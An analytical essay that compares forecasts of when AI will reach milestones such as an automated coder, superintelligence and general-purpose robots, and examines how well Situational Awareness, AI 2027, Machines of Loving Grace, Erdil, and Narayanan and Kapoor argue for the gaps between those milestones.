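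The group's dates have moved quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives medians of January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. These medians are very uncertain. Lifland, for example, thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the date would fall between June 2027 and October 2070.

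One of the methods behind the August forecasts is simple enough to check by hand. It starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. If the part of the uplift above 1 keeps doubling every d months, the number of months until it reaches the level of an automated coder is:

T = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the present uplift and U is the uplift corresponding to an automated coder. Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. The result depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on a METR experiment. With u = 1.04, the same formula gives spring 2030.

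In November the group shortened its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. The main reason for the change was METR's study of Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up was below 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's model, their most aggressive.

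Most of the group's methods give a date in 2027. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out gives late 2027. The group's full model, restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The speed-up that staff report in surveys gives a later date, mid-2028. These estimates are not fully independent, because most of them draw on data from one company and an error in those data could affect several at once.

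thezvi reports that Lifland's own median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Thezvi himself puts the chance of one in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and would be surprised but not shocked if none existed by the end of 2028. Naam, whose data from inside OpenAI and Google point to slower progress, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that the forecasts built on them inherit the same bias.

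Forecasters also disagree about how much time will separate the milestones. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected the automated coder sooner than Lifland did, but TED-AI later. That would be a natural view for someone who thinks programming is unusually easy to automate and judgement in other fields is slow to improve.

The dates for superintelligence are older or conditional. In January 2026 the group's forecast was 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, relaying a report in The Guardian. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's recommended scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments had not delayed it. The November update cites a simple model by Tom Davidson, in which superintelligence is about a year away if software progress can sustain itself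 without more chips. That condition is the disputed part of the argument for a software intelligence explosion.

### What the gaps between forecasts can show

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Physical work included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | Yes |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | FAOL | 2116 | Yes |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines vastly better at all professions | 10% within 2 years of HLMI, 60% within 30 | Yes |
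| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | HLMI | 2042 | Yes |
| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | FAOL | 2098 | Yes |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | No |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI | October 2032 | One task, a model car |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals | 2050, if before 2100 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals | 2047, if before 2100 | No |
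| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 to January 2030 | No |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | No |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No |
| Cotra, April 2026 | AI production parity | Mid-2032 | Yes |

The table's dates for milestones without physical work run from 2027 to 2050, and its dates for those with it run from 2032 to 2116, so the two ranges overlap. The dates depend more on who is answering and how demanding the wording is than on whether the milestone includes physical work. Subtracting the AI Futures Project's date for TED-AI from the AI Impacts date for HLMI would not give the expected wait for robots, because the two groups also disagree about how fast AI is advancing.

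The gap between two milestones is more informative when the same people date both, as Cotra does for research and production, because it then shows what they believe about the step between them. Even so, the difference between two medians usually overstates the typical wait, as Redwood Research's example of two uncertain steps showed. A belief about the step is also only as good as the reasons for it. Someone who assumes that superintelligence will quickly solve robotics will give close dates for superintelligence and general-purpose robots, but those dates add no evidence for the assumption.

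AI Impacts uses the best wording in its question about machines vastly better than people. Forecasters assume that the earlier milestone has arrived, then give the chance that the later one follows within a certain number of years. This removes the disagreement about when the earlier milestone will come. None of the forecasts in the table takes this form for robots. A useful version would be, "If AI could already do any remote job, how many years would pass before a robot could do most household and repair work in a home it had never seen?"

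## How well-known forecasts get from one milestone to the next

People who forecast short gaps between the milestones are often accused of assuming the next step instead of arguing for it. A reader can check this by asking, for each of the best-known texts, which milestone the author dates, whether they argue for the next step or only state it, what quantity supports the step, and which delays they name.

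Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he expects AI to be able to do the work of the best AI researchers by the end of 2027, and superintelligence to follow perhaps a year later. He had money at stake because he launched the essays alongside an investment fund for AGI, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis.

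In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Anthropic head Dario Amodei avoids the term AGI and describes "powerful AI", which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

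AI 2027, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, appeared in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, which has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027 and a superintelligence by December.

Two other texts from the same month argue for slower change. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, expects that automating all remote work will take about 20 years. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

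| Text | What the author dates | Next step | Supporting quantity | Delays named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | AI that can do AI research, by the end of 2027 | Superintelligence: argued at length. Robots: argued briefly | 100 million AI researchers and tenfold faster progress; nothing comparable for robots | Chips, hard-to-automate tasks, harder ideas; robot testing and production |
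| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Powerful AI without a body, possibly in 2026 | Faster science: argued. General-purpose robots: no forecast | 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 | Slow experiments, missing data, complexity, human institutions, physical laws |
| AI 2027 | Superhuman coder, March 2027 | Superintelligence: argued. Capable robots: stated. Growth in robot numbers: argued | Research up to 2,000 times faster; a robot economy that doubles in about a year | Chips for experiments; regulation, briefly |
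| Erdil | All remote work automated, around 2045 | Faster growth across the economy: argued. Physical work: stated | Nvidia's revenue; the computing power of all human brains | Chips, data, the messiness of real jobs |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No milestone | Slow spread of AI: argued | The history of earlier technologies | Product development, adoption, changes in how people work |

### The step to superintelligence

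In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues for this step with a calculation that starts from the chips he expected to be available in 2027, equivalent to tens of millions of Nvidia's A100s. Going by 2024 prices, those chips would produce about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) an hour. He assumes that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the chips could do the thinking of very roughly 200 million people. If half the chips were kept for experiments, the rest could run 100 million automated researchers, compared with the few hundred people doing this research at a leading company in 2024.

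He infers only a tenfold speed-up from this enormous increase, because the AI researchers would still have to share the chips for experiments. Algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, so ten years of progress in a single year would make them roughly 100,000 times as efficient. He considers that enough to go from human-level AI to superintelligence.

He also addresses the objection that ideas get harder to find. Algorithms had become about 100 times as efficient in four years, while he guesses that a leading company's research effort had grown perhaps tenfold. In the growth model used for software explosions, that gives an r of 2, well above the threshold of 1. But the result depends heavily on his guess about research effort. If effort had grown 2.4-fold a year, as Tadepalli later estimated for research staff, r would be 1.3, which is still above 1 but below the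 threshold of about 1.8 that may apply when the supply of chips is fixed.

The objection Aschenbrenner finds most compelling comes from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet they contribute little to the leading models. Bradbury thinks this is because they lack computing power, which suggests that 100 million automated researchers would be short of it too. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics work on other problems and don't know the companies' unpublished methods. Both explanations fit the facts, so we can't tell from this example how much adding researchers would achieve.

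Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors use a different method. They estimate how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help, then divide by how much AI speeds up the work. Suppose that the speed-up grows by the same percentage each time the work advances by as much as people alone would manage in a year. If it rises from a at the start of a step to b at the end, the step takes:

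T = H × (1 − a/b) / (a × ln(b/a))

H is the number of years that people alone would need. According to AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, people would need 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best AI researchers to one that is vastly better. The speed-up rises from 25 to 250 over this step, so the formula gives less than four months. The final step, to superintelligence, would take people 95 years, but with a speed-up that rises from 250 to 2,000 it would take about two months.

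The forecast also gives an argument for this step, but some of the inputs are little more than guesses. Its 80 per cent interval for the 95-year estimate runs from 2.4 years to a million years. With those values, the formula gives a final step of a day and a half at the low end and almost 1,700 years at the high end. The forecast's median date for superintelligence was April 2028, four months later than in the story, and the interval around that date extended beyond 2100.

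The team also did part of the calculation after writing the story. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland says the team used the forecasts partly to decide how far apart to place the milestones, but mainly to explain its reasoning. Changing the pace of the story would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the team made few such changes.

Lifland also describes a mistake in how the original model handled progress before coding is fully automated. The team had assumed that if AI doubled research productivity, software would improve twice as fast, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. AI Futures Project corrected the mistake in December 2025. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, largely because it predicted smaller speed-ups before that point.

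The new model separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Lifland told AXRP that, as he remembered it, even unlimited coding labour would speed up software progress only about 15-fold, because chips and taste would limit it. A very fast explosion would have to come mainly from better taste, which makes each experiment more valuable. He added that almost nobody had publicly studied how quickly AI's research taste improves.

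His median estimate for the time from automated coding to superintelligence is two years, with a 20 per cent chance that it takes ten years or more. In the story, this step takes nine months, though it starts from a somewhat more capable coder.

Events have supported the early part of both forecasts. In his slower scenario, Aschenbrenner expected AI to make AI research 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026 or 2027, more than three times as fast a year later, and more than ten times as fast in 2028 or 2029. In AI 2027, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress by around the end of 2026. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before, which is close to both forecasts, although the estimate doesn't isolate gains in algorithms. Nobody has yet observed a tenfold speedup.

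### The step to robots

Both texts contain much less argument for the arrival of capable robots. Aschenbrenner used to think that robots would limit AI's effect on the physical world, but he came to see robotics as mainly a software problem. In Situational Awareness he writes that robot hardware is "well on its way to being solved" and that automated AI researchers will probably work out the rest. He expects robots to cause a few years of delay at most, partly because of physical testing and the start of mass production.

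Unlike his argument about researchers, this one includes no calculations, such as how much data robots need, what a durable hand would cost or how many rounds of testing it would take. His claim that software is the bottleneck is reasonable, and Cotra shares it. But it needs more support, because the shirt-folding test with expert operators suggests that the robot's body is part of the difficulty.

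In AI 2027, a superintelligence designs the robots. Workers build the first factories in special economic zones, following instructions on smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, and the zones make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The scenario gives some support for the growth after that by comparing it with the conversion of car factories in the Second World War and noting that a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. But it gives no separate estimate of how long it takes to invent a robot that can work in unfamiliar places.

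Robot production in the story also grows far faster than wartime production did. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, or 1,200 times Todd's estimate of roughly 10,000 humanoids a year. At the tenfold annual growth that Kokotajlo himself later suggested, based on wartime aircraft production, reaching that level would take about three years. In the story, it happens within a year of superintelligence arriving. The million may include simpler robots, and production could grow before 2028, but a superintelligence would still have to beat the wartime rate by a wide margin. Factory space is less of a problem, since 12 million robots is under 2 per cent of what Todd thinks converted car factories could make in a year.

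Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who treat AGI as able to dissolve any human institution. The scenario's special economic zones, where governments waive the usual rules, are open to that criticism. But the scenario does take some account of institutions, since new medicines still have to pass through the US drug regulator, which happens faster than ever but painfully slowly from the AI's point of view.

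Amodei avoids the problem by not forecasting robots. He asks how much extra intelligence helps with each kind of work, and lists five limits: the speed of the outside world (cells and animals take time to grow, for example), missing data, problems too complex to predict, laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects AI to get around some of these limits over time, and concludes that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10.

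That is a roughly tenfold speed-up, produced by what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The number is his judgement rather than a model's output, but he explains why he doesn't expect 100 or 1,000 times. Judging by the public evidence, his earliest date was too early. In autumn 2026, the released models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff, which is lower than his standard for powerful AI.

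### Arguments for longer gaps

Erdil bases his date on revenue. Remote jobs earn US workers about $7.4 trillion a year, and he puts the worldwide figure at roughly $20 trillion. He reasons that if AI did all this work, the industry's revenue would be about that large. Nvidia's sales of AI chips, about $100 billion in 2024, would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years if they kept growing at their earlier average rate. He expects reaching that level to take longer, since very fast growth usually slows.

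The internet is his example of such a slowdown. By his figures, internet companies' revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. In the 25 years after 2000, it doubled at most twice more, after adjusting for inflation.

Erdil uses computing power to reach a similar date. If one brain performs 10^15 operations a second, all human brains together perform roughly 10^25. He expects that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year could pay for about ten times that total. The amount of computing power matters because he doubts that AI workers will be cheap at first. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but in early 2025 AI agents were less than ten times faster at research tasks. He expects this speed advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on the tasks that people do best.

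He gives only about a 10 per cent chance that, within ten years, algorithms will improve ten times faster for several months while the world's chips no more than double. He thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as other remote work, and that chips and data would soon limit what a million AI researchers could do. He admits that these arguments "are not very strong". He expects an economic explosion eventually, but only after AI has automated much of the economy.

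In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, Erdil gave a median of 40 years for AI that could do 99 per cent of fully remote jobs, while Cotra gave 13 years and Kokotajlo four. Less than two years later, Erdil had halved his figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a technology from its innovation into useful products and its diffusion through society. In an example from the law journal Jotwell, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading most law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* divide adoption into two stages, in which people first use a new product for their old tasks and only later change how they work.

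This argument is strong about when AI will change law firms and hospitals, but weaker against the step to superintelligence, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI already do this on a large scale. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy would hold back an intelligence explosion only if AI companies needed the revenue from wider adoption, or goods from slower industries, to continue their research.

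The thesis is also hard to test. In a later guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their worldview as almost tautological. They found it strange that readers warmed to it after being disappointed by GPT-5, since it doesn't depend on how good any one model is. By the same reasoning, an impressive model isn't evidence against it. Better evidence would be how long hospitals, courts and factories take to reorganise their work around AI.

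### Public statements in 2026

In 2026, company heads and officials often moved from one milestone to another just by choosing a different word. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman announced the era of AGI. That could be true if AGI means AI that does well-specified tasks under supervision, but not if it means knowledge-work AI, because Astra finished none of Epoch AI's office tasks to the standard expected of an employee.

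President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "superintelligence". An official report that "superintelligence" has reached hospitals may now refer to a program that sorts X-rays. Anyone who reads the word in its older sense will wrongly think a milestone has passed.

Anthropic made a more careful claim in November, when it told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, which is two years of progress in one year. That threshold is specific, and reaching it would be evidence about the step to superintelligence, but Anthropic's claim was partly a forecast.

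### Errors that make the gaps look too short

Situational Awareness changes its definition of an automated researcher partway through its argument. Aschenbrenner gets his figure of 100 million researchers by counting tokens, which measures only the quantity of thought. A few paragraphs later, he asks the reader to imagine 100 million copies of Alec Radford. He does say that real automated researchers will be very smart, but that doesn't follow from the calculation. If the first AI able to do the job is only a competent researcher, the same chips give 100 million competent researchers, who may be much less useful than 100 million Radfords.

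**Treating feasibility as deployment.** In his summary of what superintelligence would do, Aschenbrenner writes that AI researchers will probably solve robotics, and in the next sentence that robots will soon be running factories. Solving robotics would make such factories feasible, but somebody would still have to make, test, install and pay for the robots. He mentions some of this work later, though readers who remember only the summary will expect the robot economy too early.

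**Multiplying optimistic steps.** A forecast can seem likely because each step in it seems likely. Suppose that someone is 70 per cent confident that knowledge-work AI will arrive by a certain date, 70 per cent confident that superintelligence would then follow within two years, and 70 per cent confident that general-purpose robots would follow within another two. The chance that all three happen on schedule is:

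P = 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

The full sequence is therefore unlikely to happen, even though the forecaster considers each step probable. The forecaster must estimate the second and third probabilities on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. If fast progress on one step makes the next more likely, those estimates should include that effect, which may justify raising them.

Many readers of AI 2027 made the related mistake of assuming that its team thought the scenario would probably come true. The title names the year the team considered most likely for AGI, but the most likely year can still be improbable, and the team members' median dates were later (Kokotajlo's was 2028 when the scenario appeared). Lifland told AXRP that the team knowingly included details it thought unlikely, such as the AI's exact goals, because a vague story would have been less useful. The scenario is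 one detailed path among many, so it is very unlikely to come true in full, even if its main dates turn out to be right.

### Errors that make the gaps look too long

Robots' failures bear on superintelligence only indirectly, through the chip factories and power stations it may need, because AI research itself doesn't require robots. Aschenbrenner mentions doubters who cite robotics as a reason to expect little from AI that can think as well as an expert. But in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while robot programs in a simulator got a key into a lock less than a fifth of the time.

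Long gaps between earlier milestones don't mean that every later gap will be long. Electricity and the internet took decades to transform the economy, which is a good reason to expect some delay with AI. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude that AI is continuous with past technologies. A step can also speed up when its bottleneck disappears. AI went from solving 31 per cent of FrontierMath's hardest problems to 97.6 per cent of a corrected set within months, whereas driverless cars took more than ten years to deal with the last few awkward cases. How quickly a new step happens depends on what holds it back.

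**Dating ability by revenue.** This is the reverse of treating feasibility as deployment. Erdil extrapolates revenue to estimate when AI will be able to do all remote work, but revenue also depends on how many firms buy the AI and at what price. His $20 trillion figure assumes that AI earns about as much as the people it replaces. Nvidia's revenue would have to double 7.6 times to grow from $100 billion to that level. If AI did the work for a tenth of the pay, 4.3 doublings would be enough, which at one doubling a year is more than three years sooner. Erdil's answer is that AI workers will be expensive at first, but this makes his date depend on the cost of running AI at least as much as on the history of fast-growing industries.

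Sceptics can also misuse multiplication, by splitting a forecast into too many steps. Even if they generously give each of ten steps a 90 per cent chance, the whole chain comes out at 35 per cent. But the steps may have a common cause, so that success at one makes the others nearly certain. There may also be other ways to reach the same milestone. For example, if AI research turns out to be hard to automate, larger models could still lead to superintelligence later. The failure of one chain therefore lowers the chance of reaching the milestone by that route and date more than it lowers the chance of ever reaching it.

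### How common unargued steps are

Situational Awareness and AI 2027 both expect superintelligence soon after AI can do AI research. Both support this with numbers and answers to objections, so it is mostly wrong to accuse them of assuming this step. Some of the numbers are very uncertain, but a critic can find the weak ones and replace them, as Lifland's own team did.

The charge is much fairer for robots. The three texts that go on to forecast a fully automated economy all argue least for this step, which depends most on the physical world. Aschenbrenner gives robots a few paragraphs and no calculation, and in AI 2027 capable robots follow almost automatically from superintelligence. Erdil, who expects a slower pace, argues carefully about remote work but then writes of AI automating the entire economy without explaining how it would learn to do the physical half.

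Short public statements support their steps less well than the long texts do. Of the three from 2026, only Anthropic's included a quantity. This sample is too small to show how common unargued steps are among forecasts in general, and it was chosen because people often cite these texts or because the speakers are powerful. A random sample would probably contain more steps with no argument at all, because famous essays have had to survive more criticism than most interviews and social media posts.
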